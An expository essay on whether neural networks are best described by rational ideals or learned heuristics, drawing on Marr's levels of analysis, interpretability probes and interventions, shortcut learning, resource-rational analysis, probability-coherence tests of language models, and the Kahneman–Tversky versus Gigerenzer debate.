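# Judging what neural networks compute against rational ideals and learned heuristics

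## The question and the background it needs

Cognitive scientists have long disagreed about how minds reach good answers. Some describe thinking as an approximation to ideal reasoning, some as the best use of limited mental resources, and some as a collection of simple rules suited to the situations people usually meet. The same disagreement has spread to artificial neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and image classifiers. Training adjusts a network until its outputs on a large set of examples are mostly right, but it doesn't specify how the network should produce them, and quite different methods may score equally well.

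Two imaginary cash registers illustrate the difficulty. In a small shop, a loaf of bread costs $4, a pack of butter $2 and a bottle of milk $3. The first register adds the prices. The second follows rules that its maker worked out from old receipts. It counts $6 if the basket contains bread and $3 if it contains milk. Bread counts for $6 because, on those receipts, bread and butter were always bought together and nobody bought more than one of any item. For bread, butter and milk, both registers show $9, and they will keep agreeing as long as customers shop this way. But if someone buys only a loaf, the first register shows $4 and the second shows $6.

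The thousand correct totals could not have shown the shopkeeper which machine was in use, because either one would have produced them. Another thousand of the same kind would not help. Testing an unusual basket would help, and so would opening the machine to see how it works.

### Three levels of description

In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr used a cash register to separate three levels at which people can understand an information-processing device. The top level concerns what the device computes and why. Marr listed what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. He pointed out that these conditions define addition, without referring to the register's digits or wires. This kind of argument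 yields a normative ideal, meaning the best possible solution to a stated problem, against which we can judge any system that faces the problem.

Marr's middle level covers the representation, such as Arabic numerals, and the algorithm, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the physical device. A supermarket till and a child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm, though they are physically very different. Marr also mentions a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that ran a standard unbeatable procedure for tic-tac-toe.

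He called the levels "coupled, but only loosely", so a claim at one level does not settle the next. Both registers compute the sum of the prices for every basket on the old receipts, but this doesn't establish whether a register carries digits or looks for bread. The ideal can still help us decide what to test. At the second register, two loaves and two packs of butter cost $6 if the customer pays for them together and $12 if the customer splits them into two equal piles. This breaks the rule that splitting a basket into piles must not change the total, but we would find the violation only by testing a basket with two loaves.

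Marr had met the problem in his own research. In 1976 he and Tomaso Poggio proposed an algorithm for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain does not use it, and in 1979 they proposed another that fitted the evidence better. Their theory of the matching problem stayed the same. They could tell the two algorithms apart because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when an experimenter pushes them to their limits or withholds information they need.

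### What a transformer does

A large language model learns by next-token prediction. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, and training adjusts the model's numerical weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) points out that the top level of analysis is the best understood for a language model, because people wrote this objective. Rational analysis, which explains behaviour by working out the optimal solution to the problem that the environment sets, also begins at this level.

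The top level alone can predict mistakes. A system built to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common string, even on tasks where frequency should not matter. Ku and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4, now an old model, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, which appears less often in ordinary writing. This result supports the top-level prediction, but it does not show what procedure GPT-4 used to count.

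Finding the procedure means looking at the network's parts. Most current language models are transformers, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out the standard design. The model turns each token into a list of numbers. This list, the residual stream, passes through a series of layers, and each layer adds something to it:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

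Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each position, a head computes how strongly to draw on each of the others, then copies in a weighted mixture of their information. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It expands the stream into a much longer list of intermediate values, called neurons, applies a simple non-linear function to each (the original version sets negative values to zero), and compresses the result back to the stream's size. At the end, the model converts the stream at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

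Every component adds to the same stream, so researchers can ask what each one contributed. Single neurons are often hard to interpret because many respond to several concepts that people would consider unrelated.

### Reading a network and changing it

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. To find out what information they contain, researchers train a probe, a simple model that predicts some quantity from the activations. It usually multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds a constant. If the probe predicts well on inputs it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the quantity.

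A network's activations may contain information that the network doesn't use. Suppose the second register's scanner logs every item it reads. A probe on that log could recover the true sum of the prices for any basket, including the lone loaf, while the register kept charging $6. The probe itself would be doing the adding, a danger that Barez and colleagues discuss at length. To guard against an overly flexible probe, Hewitt and Liang introduced a method in 2019 that trains the same probe on random labels and counts only its accuracy above that baseline. This method cannot show that anything later in the network depends on the information.

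To test a hypothesis about how a network produces its output, researchers need an intervention, which means they change the network's activations and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. They can delete the direction that a probe has found. They can also use activation patching, in which they run the network on two inputs, copy part of the activations from one run into the other, and check whether the output shifts toward that of the run they copied from.

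The two kinds of evidence can differ widely. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer language model, play both sides of research-planning conversations between people at four levels of expertise. Nobody in the conversations stated a level, so the model had to infer its partner's. A probe at layer 8 identified that level with 79% accuracy, against 25% for guessing. But when they patched in the difference between two levels at layer 8, only about 1% of the effect reached the end of the network. When they patched at layer 36, where probes did much worse, 86% did. The experiment covers one model and 28 conversations. They measured the effect with a probe at a depth where probing for expertise worked poorly, so the result depends heavily on a second check, in which they used no probe and found the transition at about the same depth.

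Probes can also miss information that a network uses, so a failed probe is poor evidence that the network ignores it. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied transformers that count objects in images. Patching some middle-layer activations changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. Interventions can mislead too. Deleting a piece of information may change nothing because a backup route supplies it, and an edit that does change the output may have disturbed more than its target.

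Interventions also show that accuracy is a poor guide to mechanism. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten training runs of one small language model, Pythia-160m, that differed only in their random starting point. The task was to finish sentences such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave a key to", where the answer is Anna. The researchers replaced the outputs of chosen attention heads with those the same heads produced on a sentence with the other answer. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if this switched the model's answer more than 90% of the time. All ten models were between 91% and 99% accurate. One head was enough in two models, four models needed two heads, and three needed three. In the last model, the smallest sufficient set found had five heads.

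In Marr's terms, the number of heads is a fact about physical realisation. The ten models could run the same algorithm spread over more or fewer parts, just as ten tills might differ in their wiring. The result shows that equal accuracy does not determine what happens at the lower levels. Only tests on unusual sentences could show whether the models would also fail on different sentences from one another.

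### Shortcuts and unfamiliar inputs

Inputs are off-distribution when they differ systematically from those a model was trained on. The lone loaf is off-distribution for a register whose rules come from receipts on which bread and butter always appear together. A heuristic is a rule that uses only part of the relevant information, so it doesn't give the right answer on every possible input. A shortcut is a heuristic whose cue accompanies the right answer in the training data, as bread accompanies a $6 charge on the receipts, but not necessarily elsewhere.

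In a small demonstration in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched category, because it had learned to classify the shapes by position rather than appearance. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller than the stars. No test that preserves the arrangement can distinguish these rules, and nothing in the training pictures favored the rule the designers intended.

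Real photographs offer the same opportunities. According to *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026), a model that saw only eight background pixels from each picture in a plant-disease collection reached 49% accuracy, where chance was 2.6%. The background therefore carries information about the disease label, but, as with probes, this does not show that a classifier given the whole picture relies on it. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) describes models that do rely on the background, recognising a cow by its pasture, and notes that the problem persists in large vision-language models.

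### How much a good record is worth

Bayes' rule puts a number on what the shopkeeper can learn from correct totals. It gives the probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose the shopkeeper gives each register a 50% probability of being the one on the counter, and one sale in a hundred is now a lone loaf. Getting 100 correct totals in a row is certain if the register adds, and has a probability of about 37% if it follows the bread rule (0.99 to the power of 100). After those totals, the probability that it adds rises from 50% to 73%. One correct total for a lone loaf would raise it to 100%. If nobody ever bought a lone loaf, the probability would stay at 50%.

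Neural networks can be in exactly that last position. He and colleagues built two small networks with different internal wiring but identical input-output behaviour at a set delay, so no number of trials at that delay could favour either network. Recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 for one network over the other after about 17 trials.

Many experiments report their results as R-squared, the share of the variation in a quantity that a predictor accounts for. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the quantity, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Suppose the shop's correct totals have a variance of 4 and the bread rule overcharges by $2 on one sale in a hundred. Its average squared error is then 0.04 and its R-squared is 0.99, even though it gets every lone loaf wrong.

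A shopkeeper deciding whether to replace a suspect register should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value to the shopkeeper multiplied by its probability. If keeping the machine carries a 10% chance of a dispute that costs $200, the expected loss is $20, and a shopkeeper who cares only about money should not pay $30 to replace it. If the dispute would cost $400, the expected loss is $40, and replacing the machine is the better choice. Decision theorists derived this standard from axioms about rational choice, and it is the usual starting point for describing a system as pursuing a goal.

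### Two questions about neural networks

The first question is which kind of mechanism a given model has. It might have a world model, an internal representation of the state and workings of some domain that it uses to produce its outputs (researchers define the term in several competing ways). It might instead have a bag of heuristics, a mechanism that combines many heuristics to reach an answer, without a single general algorithm. It might also have a mixture of the two. Opinions differ sharply. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that a network trained to predict text learns a compressed and usable model of the world. She contrasts this with the view that language models mostly retrieve approximate matches from memory. In 2025, Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*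 favored the heuristics view.

The second question is how the answer affects our ability to predict the model, especially when it pursues a goal in circumstances unlike its training. Quanta Magazine cites a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan, but its performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets. A consistent internal map would have made rerouting easy. A shopkeeper can use the theory of addition to predict the adding register's total for any basket, including baskets nobody has bought yet, but needs the list of rules to predict the other register's total. Marr made a similar complaint about the artificial intelligence of his day. Researchers mistook a heuristic program for a theory of its task, and often they could only learn whether it could handle a particular case by running it.

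## Ideal standards, with and without limits on computation

Each basket in the shop has exactly one correct price, but most problems don't have such a clear answer. A doctor with ten minutes and half a medical history can only do better or worse, and the best possible decision depends on whether we count the time limit as part of the problem. Researchers have three main ways of defining the best, and the same system can do badly by one definition and well by another.

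### Unbounded rationality

Unbounded rationality is the oldest of these standards. An agent that meets it holds beliefs that obey the laws of logic and probability, and always takes the action with the highest expected utility:

best action = the action a that maximises Σ u(o) × p(o | a)

The shopkeeper used this rule for the suspect register. Here u(o) is the value of an outcome o, and p(o | a) is its probability if the agent takes action a. The formula has no term for time or effort, so a chess player who met the standard would have to examine every possible game before making a move.

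Lieder and Griffiths (2020) recount in *Resource-rational analysis* how psychologists came to treat this standard as a hypothesis about people, and how experiments then undermined it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found, for example, that people's estimates stay too close to the number they start from. They attributed such errors to fast, fallible heuristics. But psychologists have since proposed so many heuristics that, as Lieder and Griffiths complain, it is often hard to predict which one a person will use in a new situation.

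Language models can meet or fail the same standard depending on how an experimenter questions them. Ku and colleagues describe a test in which models chose between gambles. When the models reasoned step by step, they almost always took the gamble with the highest expected value. Without the reasoning, their choices were noisy and sometimes did not depend on the probabilities. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot meet the standard.

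### Anderson's rational analysis

In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson proposed that we could explain much of human thinking by assuming it suits the environment in which people live. His method, rational analysis, has six steps:

1. Specify the goals of the system.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which it has adapted.
3. Assume as little as possible about its computational limits.
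4. Work out the optimal behaviour, given the first three steps.
5. Check the predictions against the evidence.
6. If they are wrong, revise the assumptions and repeat.

The fourth step also maximises expected utility, but it looks for a whole rule of behaviour instead of a single action:

best rule = the rule f that maximises Σ P(x, s) × u(f(x), s)

Here x is what the system observes, s is the true state of the world, f(x) is the response, and P(x, s) is how often x and s occur together in the environment the system has adapted to. That environment may be quite unlike a laboratory.

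Anderson and Robert Milson applied the method to memory in 1989. Someone who has needed a piece of information often and recently will probably need it again, so a good memory should make that information easiest to recall. Their model correctly predicted how the frequency, recency and spacing of practice affect the speed and accuracy of recall.

Rational analysis would not distinguish the two cash registers. Addition and the bread rule are both optimal on the old receipts but give different answers for a loaf bought alone, so two systems can suit one environment equally well and behave differently in another. Rational analysis can explain the second register's mistake, since its rule suits the old receipts, but only an analyst who already suspected the bread rule would have predicted it.

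### Counting the cost of thinking

Anderson's third step assumes as few computational limits as possible, but people's limits are often severe. Herbert Simon had argued in the 1950s that a rational strategy must suit the mind as well as the world. He suggested that people satisfice, meaning they take the first option that is good enough. He also wrote that part of what we call the environment may lie "within the skin of the biological organism".

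Computer scientists made this idea exact. Under bounded optimality, which Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed in 1995, the thing to optimise is the program. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program that the machine could run would do better in its environment. Some program always meets this standard, whereas no real machine could meet the unbounded one. Lieder and Griffiths apply it to a brain B in an environment E:

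best mind = the mind m, among those B can run, that maximises E[u(life history) | m, E]

The outer E[ ] stands for an average over everything that might happen. The world keeps changing while the mind deliberates, so a slow mind loses opportunities, and the formula needs no separate charge for time. For a single decision, they state the charge openly:

best heuristic = the heuristic h, among those B can run, that maximises E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of running h]

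Lieder and Griffiths define resource rationality as the best use of limited computation, where the benefit of thinking is weighed against the value of whatever else the brain could have done with the same time and resources. The agent doesn't have to solve the equation for this best use, because evolution, learning or development may already have found a good heuristic. In another version, Lieder and Griffiths average over all the environments that are possible given the agent's limited experience.

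Suppose an agent must choose between two answers and earns 1 for the correct one. It can draw samples, which might be memories or quick mental simulations. Each sample independently favours the correct answer 70% of the time, and the agent chooses the answer that most samples favour. With three samples, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784.

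| Samples | Chance of a correct majority | Net gain at 0.03 per sample | Net gain at 0.05 per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.670 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.694 | 0.634 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.687 | 0.587 |

If sampling carried no penalty, the agent should never stop drawing samples. With a penalty of 0.03 per sample, it should draw three, although it will then be wrong about one time in five. With a penalty of 0.05 per sample, it should draw one and act on it.

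A similar calculation may explain the old puzzle of why people don't always choose the option that pays out more often. When one of two buttons pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, people tend to press the first on about 70% of trials. They win 58% of the time, but would win 70% if they pressed it every time. Lieder and Griffiths cite Edward Vul and colleagues (2014), who showed that deciding based on a single sample produces this pattern. Deciding this way also earns the most per unit of time if acting takes at most three times as long as simulating the action. Higher stakes should justify more samples, and in experiments people move toward always pressing the better button as the money increases.

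People do not fully meet the standard. In one set of planning experiments that Lieder and Griffiths review, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between making good decisions and saving time, and made the same planning moves as the optimal strategy about 55% of the time.

### Predicting a language model's errors from its training

In 2024, McCoy, Yao and colleagues applied Anderson's method to language models in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. They took the goal to be the training task, next-token prediction, the environment to be internet text, and the computational limits to be those of the transformer. From this they predicted that models do better when the right answer is probable text, which is the prediction behind GPT-4's letter-counting test. They also expected the probability of the input to have a weaker effect, and models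 to do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones.

The reasoning behind the main prediction is Bayesian. Suppose a network is decoding a cipher, and its imperfect reading of the letters favours an odd sentence over an ordinary one by 100 to 1. If the ordinary sentence is 1,000 times more common in text, combining the two ratios gives odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the ordinary sentence, which is the wrong answer. A network that could decode each letter with certainty would not need to consider how common each sentence is.

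Tests of five models on 11 tasks matched the predictions. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was improbable. Its accuracy at reversing a list of words fell from 97% to 53% between the same two conditions. It translated English into the most common form of Pig Latin with 42% accuracy, and into a rare form with 23%. Better prompting raises the scores, which is consistent with the predictions because they were only that some cases would be harder than others.

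Developers have since trained models specifically to reason. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on one of the first such models, OpenAI's o1. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed, but it reopened when the researchers made a task harder, such as by asking o1 to sort words that all began with the letter i. In other cases, the difference appeared only in the number of reasoning tokens. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it produced far more tokens for the second letters.

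Both models are now old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat on models from 2025 or 2026. The figures show how the method performed, but they don't establish the error rates of current systems.

### Do a model's probabilities fit together?

Researchers can also check a system against the laws of probability without knowing the right answers. The simplest check is whether a model's probability for an event and its probability for the opposite add up to 1:

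P(A) + P(not A) = 1

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, used longer combinations. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England, with a separate query for each judgement. One of their combinations should equal zero for any coherent set of beliefs:

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

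All four models deviated from zero in a pattern that people also show. The deviations were small when a combination had as many plus signs as minus signs and grew with each extra plus sign. Larger models deviated less.

Zhu and Griffiths think this incoherence may come from a sensible procedure. In the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgement, a person has a coherent underlying probability θ but can consult it only by drawing N samples. With so few, a raw count would often be extreme, so the person combines it with a prior belief that pulls the answer toward one half:

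average judgement = (N × θ + β) / (N + 2β)

The number β measures the strength of the prior. With N = 8, β = 1 and underlying probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.2 for "B and not A" and 0.7 for "A or B", the average judgements are 0.5, 0.26 and 0.66, and the combination is 0.5 + 0.26 − 0.66 = 0.1 instead of zero. If the explanation is right, these answers violate the unbounded standard because the system is making reasonable use of a small sample. The data do not establish this, because Zhu and Griffiths concede that a rival account, in which random noise corrupts the samples, fits the responses as well.

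The simple sum can't detect this bias, because an underlying 0.6 becomes 0.58 and an underlying 0.4 becomes 0.42, which still add up to 1. A system can also pass the test with answers that carry no information about the case at hand. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives the example of a system facing questions with three possible labels. If it always answers 1/3 for a single label and 2/3 for its complement, it satisfies every identity in the test.

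Newer models do well on the simple sums, so recent tests have looked for harder ones. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models on questions that depend on something they must first infer. In one, news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and a certain newspaper may be careful or careless, to judge by its past reports. The probability of closure should equal the average of its probabilities in the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is:

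0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation and compared a model's direct answer with the one its other answers implied. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were inconsistent in ways that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. The same models nearly always passed the simple check that the probabilities of all the cases add up to 1.

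Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its other answers implied, while Gemini's tended to be lower, so Potash suspects the inconsistencies come from each model's training rather than a heuristic they all share. Large inconsistencies also tended to occur with large errors, partly because two conflicting answers cannot both be right. This makes the check useful when the correct answer is unknown, though the estimates of persistent inconsistency are based on only 57 items and have wide margins of error.

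Good arithmetic with probabilities doesn't guarantee good reasoning about them. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tests logical reasoning with expressions of probability. Only 9 of 29 models beat the chance baseline, although many of the others were small.

A test can also be too strict to be informative. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes to read probabilities from models' activations and checked them against four constraints at once, with a tolerance of one part in a hundred million. No model satisfied all four on more than 0.206% of the pairs in any domain. Few people would expect any physical system to pass such a test, and measuring how far a system falls short is more useful than checking whether it does.

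### Do reasoning models adjust their effort?

A model that uses computation well should do more of it when the extra computation helps. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) studied this in *Are More Tokens Rational?* with a puzzle that resembles a panel of switches and a lamp. Two of the switches control the lamp by a known rule, such as "both must be on", and the model must find the pair from a record of trials. It can check one pair at a time against all the trials, or go through the trials one at a time and cross off the pairs each trial rules out. Crossing off requires the model to keep track of many pairs. There are 3 possible pairs with 3 switches and 120 with 16.

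DeepSeek and Qwen models mostly checked pairs one by one when there were few switches and moved toward crossing off as the number of switches grew. When the rule was "exactly one must be on", under which a trial often rules out fewer possibilities, the DeepSeek models crossed off less often and the Qwen models hardly ever did. Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality can emerge without any reward for saving computation.

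The evidence from Hu and colleagues is suggestive at best. They didn't measure how demanding crossing off is for a network, but inferred that it must be too demanding under the "exactly one" rule because the networks avoided it. Their best statistical model of the choice fitted poorly, with a pseudo-R-squared of 0.16. The networks also wrote more when there were more switches and trials, but any fixed procedure would do the same. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may reason at length because they keep track of intermediate results poorly.

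Another language model classified the strategies from the written reasoning and agreed with human labels on 86% of a test set. That reasoning may not have produced the answer, however. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers removed half of the reasoning and performance barely suffered. Some of the writing clearly helped on the switch puzzle, since accuracy collapsed when Hu and colleagues made a model answer immediately. But in Potash's tests, the two most coherent models used about 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while three of the less coherent ones used between 4,400 and 7,200. Across rewordings of one question, longer reasoning made no measurable difference to coherence.

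### Can any behaviour be made to look rational?

Hu and colleagues inferred the cost from the behaviour, which leaves them open to the main objection to rational explanations. In the sampling example, an observer who sees an agent take three samples can call this optimal by setting the cost between about 0.026 and 0.042. Five samples would be optimal at a cost between about 0.019 and 0.026, and every larger odd number has its own range. An observer who can choose the cost afterwards will therefore never find the number of samples irrational. The observer can also choose the agent's goals and prior beliefs to fit the behaviour.

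Matt Jones and Bradley Love made this complaint in 2011 about Bayesian models of the mind. They argued that the models were badly underconstrained, because researchers seldom measured the environments they assumed and ignored much of what psychologists know about mental processes. In 2012 Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called such explanations "just-so stories", after Kipling's tales of how animals got their features. They argued that modellers could adjust the priors and goals until the optimal answer matched the data, and rarely checked whether a simpler theory would fit equally well.

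Thomas Griffiths and three colleagues replied that the critics had misunderstood the aim of Bayesian modelling. They wrote that it is a framework for building theories and that its users seldom claim that people are optimal. Bowers and Davis answered that many Bayesian papers do appear to claim this.

The argument resumed over resource rationality, which also lets a modeller adjust the assumed limits on computation. In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article, the psychologist Dobromir Rahnev pointed out that people often underweight the probabilities an experimenter tells them. Both a poor decision rule and an ideal rule applied to distorted probabilities fit this behaviour. Rahnev concluded that anyone who claims people are rational needs a model with every number fixed in advance, which few papers have.

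Lieder and Griffiths largely agreed. They wrote that resource-rational analysis is a way of searching for plausible mechanisms, and that it cannot prove people rational and was never meant to. They answered the charge of just-so stories by saying that a modeller must either base an assumed constraint on evidence or test it afterwards. They also accepted that researchers still have no principled way to decide which constraints to assume.

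The reply answers the accusation of dogma, but it also makes a good fit weak evidence that the system is rational. They didn't always keep to their own rule. They responded to two other commentators, who had listed memory failures that limited brain capacity doesn't explain, by suggesting that human memory may suit the world of our ancestors, where nobody had to memorise ten-digit numbers. They may be right, but until someone tests the suggestion separately, it rescues the theory by changing the assumed environment after the first one failed.

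A rational account becomes testable when its goal, environment and costs come from somewhere other than the behaviour it explains. If researchers can't measure a cost directly, they can estimate it from one experiment and test the estimate in another. For example, if an agent takes three samples when the prize is 1, the account implies that each sample costs between 0.026 and 0.042. If the prize doubles, the agent should then take five, seven or nine samples. If it still takes three, it is not making the trade-off the account describes.

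Such predictions sometimes succeed. Researchers computed the best strategy for choosing among gambles when looking up each payoff takes effort, and found a heuristic that nobody had described before, which combines satisficing with the simple rule take-the-best. A follow-up experiment found that people do use it on the kind of problem for which it is optimal. This is much better evidence than a fit to old data, because the researchers derived the heuristic before they had any behaviour to fit.

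### What known training settles, and what it leaves open

An analyst seems to have less room to invent a goal for a trained network, because people chose its objective, data and architecture and the analyst doesn't have to guess them. McCoy and colleagues took the goal from the training procedure when they predicted that sentence probability would affect how a network decodes a cipher, and the experiment could have proved them wrong.

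The objective alone does not yield that prediction. When internet text includes a decoded cipher, the decoding is usually correct, so a perfect predictor of such text would decode an odd sentence as well as an ordinary one. The errors appear only if the network's own calculation is unreliable, and nobody derived the degree of unreliability from the architecture. We can therefore use the objective to predict which kind of mistakes should be more common, but not how many there will be. The training data often can't be examined either, because many developers do not publish them.

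Later stages of training give the analyst more freedom again. After learning to predict text, a model usually goes through instruction tuning, which adjusts it to suit human preferences, and often through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions or other desired results. McCoy and colleagues set instruction tuning aside in their first study because it is much shorter than the initial training. After testing o1, they concluded that a full analysis must include every kind of optimisation a system has undergone.

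That is sensible advice, but it makes the theory harder to refute. They attributed o1's strong results to its training in reasoning, and attributed its remaining sensitivity to probability to next-token prediction. If the sensitivity had disappeared, they could have attributed that to the reasoning training too. When the relative strength of the two objectives is unknown, the theory can fit almost any mixture of results.

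Developers could narrow the possibilities by writing down the change they expect from each training stage, then testing copies of the model saved before and after it. They also know whether the reward included a penalty for long answers. If it did, a resource-rational account of the model could take the penalty on thinking from the training code instead of inferring it from the model's behaviour.

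## Heuristic toolkits and when simple rules are rational

On a resource-rational account, a simple rule is a compromise that people would replace with something better if thinking took no time or effort. Psychologists disagree about whether this is true. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied the errors that people's simple rules produce. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that a simple rule can be more accurate than a complicated one even when gathering information and computing take no time or effort.

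### Heuristics as a source of error

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) compares judging a probability with judging a distance. The more sharply we see an object, the closer it seems. This rule usually works because, within any one scene, distant objects look more blurred than near ones. But people tend to overestimate distances when visibility is poor and underestimate them when it is good.

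Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge probabilities and quantities by simple rules. With representativeness, we judge how likely someone is to be an engineer by how much the person resembles one. With availability, we judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. With anchoring, we start from some number and adjust it too little.

In one experiment, participants read personality sketches drawn from a group of 100 people. Some participants learned that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others learned the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given sketch describes an engineer should be 5.44 times as high in the first case, but the two sets of answers were nearly the same. When a sketch contained nothing relevant to the person's job, participants put the probability that the person was an engineer at 50% in both cases, though with no sketch they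 correctly answered 70% and 30%.

Another question asked which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, would record more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies were boys. Of 95 students, 53 answered that the numbers would be about the same, and 21 chose the smaller hospital. The binomial formula gives about 55 such days for the smaller hospital and 25 for the larger.

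In a study of anchoring, participants watched a wheel of fortune spin and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' member countries were African. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. This is hard to reconcile with a resource-rational explanation, which implies that people should think harder when more depends on the answer.

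### Are they really errors?

The best-known example comes from a 1983 paper by Tversky and Kahneman. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about social justice. They then chose whether she was more probably a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Gigerenzer (1997) puts the share who chose the feminist bank teller at 80% to 90%. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so this violates a basic law of probability:

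P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of these supposed errors do not violate probability theory, and developed the point in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996). Some statisticians apply probability only to repeated events, so they would not apply it to a single case like Linda. In ordinary English, "probable" can also mean plausible, and between 20% and 50% of participants seem to take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. When researchers ask how many women in a group of people like Linda fit each description, the error rate falls from about 85% to 20% or less.

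Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that they had discovered the effect of frequencies themselves. They had asked participants to estimate the sizes of two groups in a health survey of 100 men, those who had had a heart attack and those who were over 55 and had had one. When participants estimated percentages, 65% gave the second group the higher figure, and when they estimated numbers of men, 25% did. Kahneman and Tversky thought that counting people makes it easier to notice that one group contains the other. If so, counting shouldn't help someone who sees only one of the two questions. They asked separate groups of students one question each about 1,000 women like Linda. The median answer was "more than 50" for feminist bank tellers and "13–20" for bank tellers.

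Gigerenzer objected that nobody in this experiment had contradicted themselves, since different people answered the two questions. Kahneman and Tversky had anticipated this objection by comparing the experiment to drug trials, which can show that one drug works better than another even though no patient takes both. The comparison is a good one, because the students' answers were incoherent as a group, meaning they could not all have come from one consistent set of estimates.

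The dispute over norms was partly a misunderstanding. Kahneman and Tversky accused Gigerenzer of holding that no standards apply to judgements about single events. A later analysis, *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, concludes that he accepted that such standards might exist but objected that researchers had assumed them without argument.

Gigerenzer also complained that the heuristics were too vague to explain anything, much as critics complained about rational explanations with adjustable goals and costs. A psychologist can cite representativeness when people ignore how common engineers are, and anchoring when they give the same information too much weight. Kahneman and Tversky replied that researchers can measure representativeness separately. When one group ranked occupations by how well a person fitted the stereotype and another ranked them by probability, the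 two rankings were almost identical. This is good evidence that people use resemblance, but it doesn't specify the steps they follow or predict when they will use something else.

### Take-the-best, step by step

Gigerenzer wanted heuristics precise enough to run on a computer. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, described one called take-the-best, for deciding which of two objects scores higher on some measure. Their test case was the populations of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. A person who recognises only one of two cities chooses that one. A person who recognises both goes through a list of yes-or-no cues:

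1. Look at the cues in order of validity, starting with the best.
2. Stop at the first cue that one city has and the other lacks.
3. Choose the city that has it, and ignore all the remaining cues.

A cue's validity is how often it picks the right answer when it picks one at all:

validity = correct inferences using the cue / all inferences possible using the cue

Being the national capital has a validity of 100% but distinguishes only 2% of pairs. The next most valid cues are having hosted a major exhibition (91%) and having a soccer team in the top league (87%). If neither of two cities is the capital or has hosted an exhibition, and only one has a top-league team, take-the-best picks the city with the team, even if the other has a university and an intercity train station.

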